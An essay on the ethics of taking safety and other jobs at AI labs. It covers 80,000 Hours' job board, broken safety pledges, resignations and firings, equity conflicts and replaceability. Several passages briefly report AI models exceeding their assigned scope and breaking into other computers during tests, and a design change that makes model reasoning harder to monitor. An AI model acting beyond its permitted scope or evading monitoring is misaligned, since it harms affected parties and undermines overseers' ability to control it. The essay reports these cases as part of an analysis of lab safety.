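80,000 Hours claims only that each job it lists may be among the best opportunities for some of its readers. It tells people to treat a listing as a positive signal and to research the employer themselves. But a student looking at the board wants to know about her own prospects, and may easily read "some of our readers" as "you". Staff normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they know the organisation and the type of role, and longer if they don't. A minute could be enough if somebody has already studied the team carefully, but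 it is too short to discover that the team has stopped doing what it used to do.

Safetywashing makes lab jobs especially hard to vouch for, because a company can use job titles, as well as research papers, to look careful. Raemon pointed to an advertisement for a job on OpenAI's alignment team that asked for people keen to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". He thought there was a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job, and asked Barnes how he would know if OpenAI were labelling unhelpful jobs "alignment".

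Barnes replied that he looked at what each team was for. This team was working on how to keep AI systems following human intentions once people could no longer supervise them directly, and he didn't expect that description to be a straightforward lie. He said he already left some supposed safety jobs at OpenAI off the board because he wasn't confident in them. He would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it adopted a goal less related to safety.

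Raemon thought Barnes was trusting the company's statements after it had broken its word. He also pointed out that, even if the company wasn't lying, it might be using "alignment" ambiguously, deceiving itself about whether the work would help with much more powerful systems, or doing the work badly despite good intentions. An adviser could therefore rule out deliberate lies and still face any of these problems.

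Others thought the suspicion went too far. One commenter said that people who joined OpenAI to research catastrophic risk had basically not ended up doing other work against their will, and that its recent papers on supervising AI systems were obviously attempts at safety research. Elizabeth, one of the sharpest critics, conceded that she had mixed up two questions: whether a team produces useful research, and whether OpenAI uses that research to make its products safer. The first is much easier to check. Barnes's one-year test checks it reasonably well, although a year is a long time to keep sending people to a team that isn't producing useful research.

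An outside recommendation gives a company credibility that it can't easily produce for itself. If OpenAI calls a job alignment research, a sceptical applicant may doubt it, but if 80,000 Hours lists the same job, an organisation known for caring about AI risk appears to have confirmed the label. Habryka, who took part in the forum discussion, compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency and said that such an agency fails at its main task if it can't give bad ratings. He mentioned FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, whose founder many people had trusted because of what effective altruists said about him.

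### How readers come to infer approval

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for what speakers communicate without saying it. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher hasn't called the student a bad philosopher, but readers will take him to mean it, because a helpful referee would have mentioned any talent for philosophy.

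Someone reading a job board can reason in the opposite direction. She finds OpenAI on a list made by people who aim to help her do good. She assumes they would mention it if they thought the company was putting everyone's life at risk. They don't, so she concludes that the company is all right. Her inference is reasonable because, as a commenter told Barnes, 80,000 Hours basically does endorse many of the organisations on the board, so it usually gives her the correct answer.

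Speakers can cancel an implicature by saying that they don't mean it. The teacher could add that he has never seen the student's philosophical work, but he has to say so in the letter. A disclaimer in an FAQ that most applicants never open doesn't cancel the implicature for them. Barnes has written that the board's layout and FAQ let it share jobs that are valuable mainly as training without too much risk of misunderstanding. The poll gives some reason to doubt this, though it was taken before several of the improvements.

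There is a little direct evidence on how people read the lab listings. In *Jan Leike*, a forum discussion of a well-known safety researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, a reader wondered whether effective altruists should still try to join OpenAI, and said 80,000 Hours was "still recommending it". The reader had taken a recommendation of certain jobs as a recommendation of the company. In the comments on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, which announced a YouTube channel, somebody described following the links from a video to the job board and finding that three of the first five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article about whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The commenter thought tens of thousands of people might take the same route if one viewer in a hundred considered a new career. These are only two remarks, and the first five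 jobs on the board change from day to day. But both commenters read forum discussions about AI careers, so they are probably better informed than most visitors to the board.

Catholic theologians use "scandal" to mean leading others into wrongdoing by example, and even an innocent act can cause it. St Paul told the Christians of Corinth that eating meat from pagan sacrifices was harmless in itself, but that they shouldn't do it where a less confident believer might see them and join in against his conscience.

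The less confident believer is like someone who sees a lab's security job on the 80,000 Hours job board, decides that the company must be respectable, and takes a job there in sales or model training. If those jobs are wrong, 80,000 Hours has helped lead him into one, though it meant to recommend only the security job. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the other jobs are fine.

Thomas Aquinas added that some people stumble because they don't understand what they see. For their sake, one should put off certain good acts until one has explained them, but if they still take offence after the explanation, one may go ahead. On this view, 80,000 Hours may list a security job at a company it distrusts if it first explains the listing where an ordinary reader will see it. Someone who reads a clear warning and then applies for a sales job is responsible for his own mistake. Without such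 a warning, as one commenter told Barnes, the misunderstanding is partly the reader's fault and partly 80,000 Hours', because anyone could have predicted it.

### Supplying labour

Even a perfect disclaimer wouldn't answer some objections. One commenter on Raemon's post imagined the board advertising for an environmental manager at BP. Cleaning up spills and monitoring emissions is good work, but it also improves the oil company's reputation and makes strict regulation less likely. Another reader didn't find such a listing obviously absurd. Printing "we dislike this company" above the advertisement wouldn't answer the objection, because BP would still get its environmental manager. A critic who wants labs to run short of safety staff should therefore argue about the effects of hiring, not endorsement.

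Elizabeth asked whose plans would change for the better because OpenAI's safety jobs were on 80,000 Hours' job board. Anyone likely to do well in them had surely heard of OpenAI. In that case the listing mostly reaches undecided people, who then apply because of 80,000 Hours' good reputation. She made an exception for security engineers, who might not have thought of working at OpenAI.

Defenders sometimes play down the harm of a listing by saying that the jobs will be filled anyway, but this also weakens their case for listing them. If a listing hardly affects who applies, it does little harm by supplying labour, but it also does little good and still implies approval. A commenter gave a better reply, expecting the job board's readers to care more about preventing a catastrophe than OpenAI's other applicants do. If so, a listing could improve the mix of applicants without adding many more.

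### Warnings, two lists or none

Barnes chose to add warnings and list fewer jobs. A warning is easy to add and lets 80,000 Hours keep recommending jobs it believes in, but people disagreed over how harsh it should be. Habryka drafted one that compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm, and recommended against every job there outside security and safety. His opponent, who didn't want to give bad advice by sounding more certain than he was, preferred to say that the comparison might be apt and that thoughtful people disagreed about whether to slow AI down.

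Very blunt warnings can also hurt applicants. If 80,000 Hours publicly tells them to treat a company as hostile, the company may treat them as hostile in return. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept the consequences, and that applicants should never hide whose advice they had followed.

A different commenter doubted that any wording would help. They thought a warning might even make the job look better, because readers would assume that 80,000 Hours must have an exceptional reason for listing a position at such a dangerous company. But that assumption does harm only if it is false. 80,000 Hours can state its reason beside the advertisement, and it shouldn't list the job if it has none.

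Another proposal was to split the board in two. One part would list only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind, and the other would list any job that might do good, preferably under a different name and on a different website. A milder version would hide the riskier jobs until the reader clicked to see more. Either would let casual visitors see at a glance which employers 80,000 Hours trusted. But the first part would then be a full endorsement of the employers in it. Although 80,000 Hours says it prefers to assess types of roles, it would have to decide publicly whether Anthropic belonged on the trusted list, which would be awkward because its main funder has a family connection to the company.

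Listing only some of a lab's jobs makes 80,000 Hours less likely to vouch for a bad one, but it has much less effect on what readers conclude about the company. One commenter who liked Barnes's policy still worried that readers would assume the recommendation extended to OpenAI's other vacancies, an assumption that would be sensible for most employers on the job board.

If 80,000 Hours removed a lab from its job board altogether, it would stop vouching for the lab, implying approval of it and supplying it with labour, but it would also stop helping the lab find security engineers. A commenter who wanted 80,000 Hours to withdraw its "seal of moral approval" from the whole industry hoped that public disgrace would make it harder for labs to hire and raise money. Removal alone wouldn't cause that disgrace, because 80,000 Hours tells readers to draw no conclusion from a job's absence. It would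 also have to announce why it had removed the lab.

The case for adding a warning to a lab's listing rather than removing it depends on how many people heed the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listing leads two people to take security jobs, doing one unit of good each, and one person, who now thinks well of the company, to take a capabilities job, doing five units of harm. The listing does three units of net harm, so removing it would be better. If a warning kept away four out of five of the people who would have taken the capabilities job and none of the security engineers, the expected harm would fall to one unit and the listing would do one unit of net good. If it kept only half of them away from the capabilities job, the expected harm would be two and a half units, and removing the listing would still be better. 80,000 Hours could try to measure how many people heed warnings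 by asking the people it has sent to labs what they thought the listing meant.

As of its July 2026 announcement, 80,000 Hours had not said it would change how it treats lab jobs. But the job board's users have become a narrower group, and about 88% of those since the organisation's turn towards AI in 2025 had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs. For most of them, the lab listings are close to what they are looking for, so it matters more that the warning appears beside the job.

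### A public list and a private conversation

80,000 Hours also advises people individually, and an adviser can do much that a job board can't. She can ask whether the candidate has savings, how he behaved the last time a manager pressed him to do something he disliked, and what he would do if the lab moved him to product work. She can then advise him against the security job, or recommend it while telling him that the company frightens her. He is unlikely to mistake that recommendation for approval of the company, and she can correct him if he does.

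Barnes accepts that some advice is unsuitable for a job board. He has said that he wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a kind person would do less damage in it than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He also wouldn't list a job that a person had to do badly in order to do good. He might list one in which the average recruit would make things worse if he thought the board's readers would make things better, though he couldn't think of an example. That would rely on a guess about people he hasn't met, which an adviser could check in a private conversation.

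A friend who already knows the candidate could give the same advice with even less risk of misunderstanding. But nobody else can criticise private advice. Ellen and Raemon could complain about the job board's listings because everyone could see them, and 80,000 Hours changed the listings as a result. If it had sent the same people to OpenAI through confidential calls, it might have gone much longer without hearing an objection. It seems reasonable to keep listing jobs that most people could do safely, with the reasons for listing them, and to discuss in person the jobs that need unusual independence.

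### Carlsmith's attempt to say how much he endorses

Working at a lab also sends a message, even if the employee never recommends her job to anyone. Joe Carlsmith wrote his essay on joining Anthropic partly to control that message.

He admitted that his choice expressed some approval. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. But he did not endorse everything it had done or said. He believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, including its leaders, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He wrote that everyone who chose to work at Anthropic should face the possibility that the company would help cause human extinction. In future he wouldn't feel bound to defend it, or to speak out every time he disagreed with it.

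This works for anyone who reads the essay, since it would be very hard to finish it believing that Carlsmith had certified Anthropic as safe. It also improves on the board's disclaimers by explaining what he approves of as well as what he doesn't, so readers can replace their guess with something more accurate. But one reader complained that the passages he had put in bold gave a very different impression from the rest, and people who skim might take away only one of the two.

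Most people who hear about Carlsmith's job won't read his essay. They will learn that a philosopher known for his warnings about AI now helps write the principles for Anthropic's model, and many will find that reassuring. Carlsmith accepts that some of this may be inevitable. The disclaimer will also become less informative with time, because it describes what he thought of Anthropic when he joined. If the company later does something he considers reckless and he says nothing, he will have kept to what he wrote, but readers won't be able to tell whether he objects.

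## What safety staff have changed at labs, and what labs have changed in them

An employee who thinks her lab is being reckless can argue with her managers, speak out in public or resign. Defenders of lab jobs hope that careful people will change what a company does, while critics expect the company to ignore them or to change them before they have any influence.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to improve it from within "voice". He argued that the Nigerian railway kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. A lab whose most worried researchers resign might get worse in the same way. But Hirschman also thought that voice works better when people might leave, because managers listen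 to them more.

Someone who resigns from a company that endangers the public still has to live with the danger, unlike a passenger who escapes a bad railway's delays by no longer using it. She therefore has a reason to stay while she has any influence, and the reason seems stronger as the company gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. Hirschman was thinking of officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them in advance. A researcher who always asks for more testing could become just as easy to ignore.

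It is hard to tell when staff deserve credit for a company's decision. The best evidence would be a decision that staff asked for before the company had its own reasons to make it, that required the company to give something up, and that outsiders were not demanding just as strongly. Very few known cases meet all three conditions.

### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over the four years.

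Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

This case counts against relying on voice to change a lab. The team had a public promise of computing power and a co-founder of the company to lead it, and it still couldn't get what it was promised. A new recruit would have much less to bargain with. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

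Anthropic's broken promise is harder to interpret. Its 2023 responsible scaling policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentioned the dropped pledge again when Coxon resigned.

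Safety staff may have fought this change and lost, but some of them may have wanted it. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had already told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if a model might or might not be dangerous, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, since other companies might stop too or might just laugh and carry on. Someone who thinks like that could see a promise to pause even if others don't as a mistake. Outsiders can't tell from the new policy who argued for what. But anyone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge lost much of their reason for being there, and had no way to hold the company to it.

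### Rules that spread

The usual example of safety staff successfully changing labs is company safety frameworks, which 80,000 Hours thinks spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Employees wrote these documents, and none of the three companies had one before 2023.

Outsiders contributed too. The nonprofit now called METR had developed the idea of responsible scaling and promoted it to the labs. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks. Without safety staff, the companies might have written similar but probably vaguer frameworks a year later because governments wanted them.

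Labs also adopted the frameworks more readily than the hardest commitment in them, the promise to stop. A lab can easily publish tests and thresholds, and doing so will please some customers and regulators. A promise to stop is harder to keep, and Anthropic kept its promise only until it seemed likely to matter. So the staff who drafted these policies probably changed how labs test their models, but there is much less evidence that they changed what a lab will do when a test goes badly and a competitor is close behind.

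OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence on that point. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. Someone had to design and run those tests and report the unwelcome result before the company could act on it.

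However, customers also dislike a model that does things they haven't authorised. OpenAI was by then facing a Senate investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face and had already paused some of its training. A company that didn't care about extinction risk might have made the same decision to avoid lawsuits. Nolan attributes the summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among staff, but the companies were also investigating models that had broken into other people's computers, so some change was likely anyway.

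### The letter and the companies' approval

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by lab employees, is a more limited use of voice than it first appears. It asked only for the tools to slow AI development, and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered this one of the letter's strengths, since people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down.

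The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Almost a quarter of them (267) withheld their names, even though several of the industry's most senior people had signed openly. By September the total had passed 1,300. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who had coined the term "pacing", guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

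OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and reports Anthropic's view that its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

The letter probably didn't persuade Anthropic of anything. Metz and Ghaffary point out in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. Its chief executive also signed the letter. OpenAI may have moved further, but its statement committed it to nothing. A month later, on 28 August, it began training a model that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra.

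Even if the letter changed no executive's mind that week, it may still have done some good by showing nervous employees how many colleagues agreed with them, and by giving politicians a request that the companies had already accepted in public.

### What leaving achieved

Much more visible changes followed Coxon's resignation in September. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing that week. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate onto the same bill.

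Before leaving Anthropic, Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that a company under pressure would have to cut corners later.

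He was one of several people who gave warnings when they left. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes guardrail researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. The table lists some of the better-known departures.

| Left | Who | Job | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever | Products had taken priority over safety |
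| August 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic's safety team | Companies are racing to build machines much smarter than people, and "we may not survive this" |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | Neither company is acting responsibly |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Companies aren't nearly careful enough, and their culture has to change |

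The least senior of them had the largest effect. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile, describes someone whom colleagues considered a normal researcher and who wasn't known for speaking about safety, which may have made him more believable. People in the AI safety community also helped by spreading his statements quickly. He says he made the decision alone and asked them for advice afterwards. Some supporters of faster AI development regard the episode as a coordinated campaign for regulation.

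The timing mattered at least as much. METR had just published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which shocked Coxon shortly before he resigned. METR depended on cooperation from OpenAI, whose main technical contact for the investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there. After Coxon's post, Hubinger and Marks confirmed from inside Anthropic that its staff fear extinction. Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. If any one of these people had acted differently, the result might have been smaller, so it makes little sense to ask whether leaving a lab or speaking up from inside one deserves the credit.

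The episode isn't much of an argument for taking a capabilities job either. People listened to Coxon because he had spent three years making models more powerful, but a friend had tried to talk him out of that work because it might be dangerous for the world. Nobody could have planned on 115 million views, and people who leave later will probably get fewer. Robinson began his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by admitting that such warnings had become "something of a cliché".

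### A bill that employees hadn't seen coming

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders learned that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Wiblin thought it was dangerous because the government could have halted a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington and proved an imminent risk, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden several state laws, including requirements that companies publish their safety plans.

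Wiblin understood why Anthropic didn't want to give broad power over the company to the Trump administration, parts of which were hostile to it. But he thought states should keep the power to stop a dangerous model. He also complained that Anthropic had promoted the bill in a way that made it very hard for people inside or outside the company to object.

Many of Anthropic's employees presumably want strong regulation. When Carlsmith joined in 2025, a reader of his remarked that many people there seemed to share his fears, but that this didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. The draft bill supports that suspicion. A safety researcher can be influential in her field and still not know what the policy team is sending to Congress.

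After fierce public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei admitted the company could have handled the matter better. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small because they still wouldn't let states halt a model. He urged employees to keep objecting and expected the policy team to listen if they did. In his opinion, such pressure has a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort behind it, partly because companies fear that staff will see them as the bad guys and leave. This is Hirschman's point about voice and exit, and it also means that an employee's influence depends on whether her managers think she would leave.

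### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also fire the employee. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been trying to change how the company worked, and had arguably done as much as anyone at their level could. Korbak had worked with METR, Wang had worked on pacing, and Balesni was trying to get several labs to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

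Many researchers consider reading a model's written reasoning one of the best ways to detect harmful plans. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently changed its models to think for longer between written steps, which may make them more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist called earlier press reports about the design "confused", but agreed that a race towards models with unreadable reasoning would be dangerous.

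The dismissals resulted from an investigation into who had leaked information about that design. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, another *Wall Street Journal* report, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI fired the three a week later in simultaneous meetings. The company says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns.

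The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they worked within the rules at the time, that those rules were still being developed during the METR investigation, and that senior people knew about Balesni's discussions with other companies. OpenAI gave them different reasons. It told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says she opened it by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. On 9 October, OpenAI repeated that there had been a breach of trust but still didn't say exactly what it was, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

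Outsiders can't determine who is right. If the three did pass on secrets, most companies would have fired them, and the case is little evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent. If OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics, it probably wouldn't say so. Understanding AI points out that remaining employees can't tell either, and some of them will soon have to decide whether to raise concerns of their own. Korbak has heard from former colleagues that they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. The dismissals may therefore have made staff less willing to speak up, whatever the company's reasons were.

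The three had publicly criticised the industry, and Korbak had criticised OpenAI itself, without immediate punishment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. So a candidate who asks current staff whether they can speak freely may get an honest answer that is no longer true a month later.

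Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside groups. OpenAI says it is still committed to outside review and has tried having researchers from METR and Redwood Research work inside the company. METR said OpenAI removed some of METR's findings from what METR could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, except to information about the design of its models.

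### Shares and silence

Labs have also had ways to keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper then revealed the practice in Vox, and after a public outcry OpenAI dropped it and let former staff keep their shares.

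This is probably the clearest case in which employees changed a lab's conduct. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping them silent and had shown no sign of relenting, but it did so within days. However, the change came from a man who had already resigned and was working through a journalist. It also concerned how the company treated its staff, so it doesn't show that employees could have stopped a model.

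Other restrictions remained. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked the companies to support open criticism. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A company needs some confidentiality to protect its technology, and safety researchers who want better security need it too. But the facts most relevant to the public, such as how a model works and why it misbehaved, are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. Carlsmith's arrangement lets him write freely about everything except his work at Anthropic, which is the part only an insider could describe.

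Shares can influence an employee even without any agreement. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why someone who would be evaluating Claude's character felt comfortable accepting shares. If he concluded a model was too dangerous to release, he could lose a large sum by saying so. The reader thought refusing the shares was one of the most basic precautions he could take.

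An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He said that when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, he didn't notice the loss affecting him. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought his colleagues' opinions, his status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him more. He may well be right, but that is a reason to worry about those influences as well as the money.

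Carlsmith took longer to answer and conceded more. He agreed that the conflict was real, especially for leaders, who have both the most shares and the most influence. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He said he could give much of it away, and he also mentioned freedom, security and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he understood the job better, since he could still give them up later. By then, owning them might have affected his judgement about whether to do so.

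Carlsmith noted that a lab could pay its safety staff entirely in cash. If it instead paid them less than their colleagues, some good researchers would choose capabilities work. Owning shares can help a safety employee in an internal argument, because someone who says "this will cost me money too" is hard to accuse of not caring about the company. But shares make her less credible outside the company, because listeners can't easily tell which of her statements serve its interests.

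Promising shares to charity removes only part of the conflict of interest. One Anthropic employee has legally committed half of his shares and says the company matches such donations, by as much as three to one for early staff. He no longer stands to get rich from that half, but if he cares about the causes, he still has a reason to want the share price to rise, and the matching strengthens that reason.

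Coxon left Anthropic after four months with none of its shares, so he could truthfully say that he had nothing to gain from its valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, and his warning could reduce their value. That is some evidence of his sincerity, but most people who have worked at labs have some financial interest in them.

### Do employees stop worrying?

80,000 Hours spoke to several people who warned against lab jobs because colleagues can change someone's mind without giving good reasons. It guesses that few employees will completely reverse their views, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

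Evidence from 2026 suggests that people can work at a lab for years and remain frightened. After Coxon resigned, Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10%, which is at least as high as the estimates of researchers in general. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

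That doesn't rule out drift. Anthropic's founders were worried before the company existed, so its senior staff may have started out more afraid than the people they hired. Someone's estimate of the danger could also stay the same for years while she gradually becomes convinced that her company has to win. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel "locked in a race", because they expect any competitor to be less responsible. He told Mills that this sometimes became excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

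Coxon's history fits this. He already worried about superintelligence while he was at OpenAI, but he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary. As long as he believed that, he could work on pretraining with a fairly clear conscience. To find out how common such changes are, someone would have to survey the same people before they joined a lab and again some years later, asking about the danger and what they would refuse to do.

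### Would an adviser notice?

Career advisers also have conflicts of interest. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder has a family tie to Anthropic. Even without improper orders, staff who like their funder and know people at Anthropic could find it a little easier to think well of the company.

Wiblin's attack on Anthropic's bill is good evidence against the crudest version of this worry. He started with Anthropic, before OpenAI, and told Anthropic's employees to oppose their own company. But criticising a bill is easier for an adviser than no longer sending people to a company. In 2024, after OpenAI had broken its word, 80,000 Hours limited its OpenAI listings to security and safety jobs. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. When 80,000 Hours announced changes to its job board that July, it didn't say it would treat lab jobs any differently.

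One innocent explanation is that 80,000 Hours considers an openly announced change of policy less serious than a secret attempt to silence former staff. Another is that it thinks Anthropic's safety jobs are worth doing whatever the company has promised. An outsider can't tell what the advice would have been without the funder's influence. 80,000 Hours could make this easier to judge by saying in advance what would lead it to remove each lab's jobs, and by applying the same standard to Anthropic as to OpenAI.

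The conflict of interest may also spread beyond the labs. If Anthropic's employees become rich and give their money to AI safety, many nonprofits that now seem independent will depend on people who made their fortunes at a lab. Critics have interests too, though they don't usually lose their income if a lab fails. An activist who has spent years telling people to refuse these jobs would be embarrassed to learn that the people who ignored her had prevented a disaster.

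### Why the record doesn't decide it

We know how each of these cases turned out, but not what would have happened without the safety staff. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, but nobody knows what the company would have built if the team had never existed. The result might have been worse, or the company might have found it harder to recruit idealistic engineers. Successes are also easier to miss than failures. If a security engineer prevents a theft, or a researcher talks her manager out of a reckless experiment, there may be nothing to report, and their contracts may forbid them to mention it.

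The people who tell the stories aren't a fair sample either. Suppose 100 safety researchers join labs, and managers listen to 50 of them and ignore the other 50. Five of those they listen to leave anyway, and 30 of those they ignore leave in frustration. Of the 35 who have left, 30 (86%) will say that nobody listened. Of the 65 who remain, 45 (69%) will say that somebody did. A candidate who talked to only one group could badly misjudge her chances of being heard, even if everyone told her the truth. Before joining Anthropic, Carlini spent twenty hours questioning people who had stayed there.

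Lab staff are also self-selected. People who trust a company are more likely to take a job there, and people who can tolerate compromise are more likely to keep it. If an employee is less alarmed than the critics after five years, the job may have changed her, or she may always have been the sort of person who would stay.

Comparing companies doesn't help much in working out what safety staff have changed, because there are only a few companies and they differ in many ways. Anthropic has more safety-minded staff than its competitors and has generally published more about the dangers of its own models. The staff may have led it to publish more, or its founders may have wanted both to publish and to hire such people. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into real companies during tests.

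## How much difference one more recruit makes

Few recruits get to change a lab's policy, but all of them do work for the lab, and some of that work may bring dangerous AI closer. A recruit can excuse her part by saying that someone else would have done it. The strength of that excuse depends on her replaceability, which is how fully someone else would do the same job if she did not.

### How 80,000 Hours backed away from the argument

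80,000 Hours used to make this argument itself. In a March 2012 post, *The replaceability effect*, it used the example of investment banking and asked whether, if banking does harm, it is wrong to become a banker when someone else would take the job. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, saw that year that the simple version was incomplete. His master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, described a chain of replacements in which the person who loses out on the job takes another one, displacing somebody else, and so on.

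Critics doubted that a person who turns down a job is replaced at all. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find, so each one who declines leaves it with one fewer employee. A commenter replied that the firm's hiring standard should rise slowly as more people enter finance and fall as they leave. In that case the firm does replace the person who declined, but later and less visibly.

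*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) examines how many more people end up doing a kind of work when one more person offers to do it. In a simple market, the answer is between zero and one. It is 0.5 if employers and workers respond equally to a small change in wages, and lower if workers can easily go elsewhere, as they can in consultancy. It is probably close to one for very specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill. On this reasoning, a lab can replace a salesperson more easily than an alignment researcher, though economists have rarely measured the effect in a particular industry.

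Todd had told Kuhn that 80,000 Hours never said people in harmful careers had no direct impact because they were replaceable. But in July 2015 he admitted, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, that the organisation had sometimes suggested early on that direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He apologised, and was particularly worried that the argument had also put people off good jobs because they thought someone else would do them just as well.

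He still believed that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows how much smaller. If a candidate turns down a job, the employer might find no one else at the same salary, or only someone much worse. If her true impact in the job is half of what it seems, he wrote, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." He suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

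80,000 Hours now applies similar reasoning to the labs. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so another recruit probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor, but this reason is weaker, because something can be hard to estimate and still matter a lot.

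The gap between the best candidate and the next is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argues that it depends on how ability varies among applicants. If hundreds are about equally good, the lab loses little when one refuses, but if one or two are far better than the rest, it loses a lot when one of those refuses, however many others applied.

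### One six-thousandth of the field

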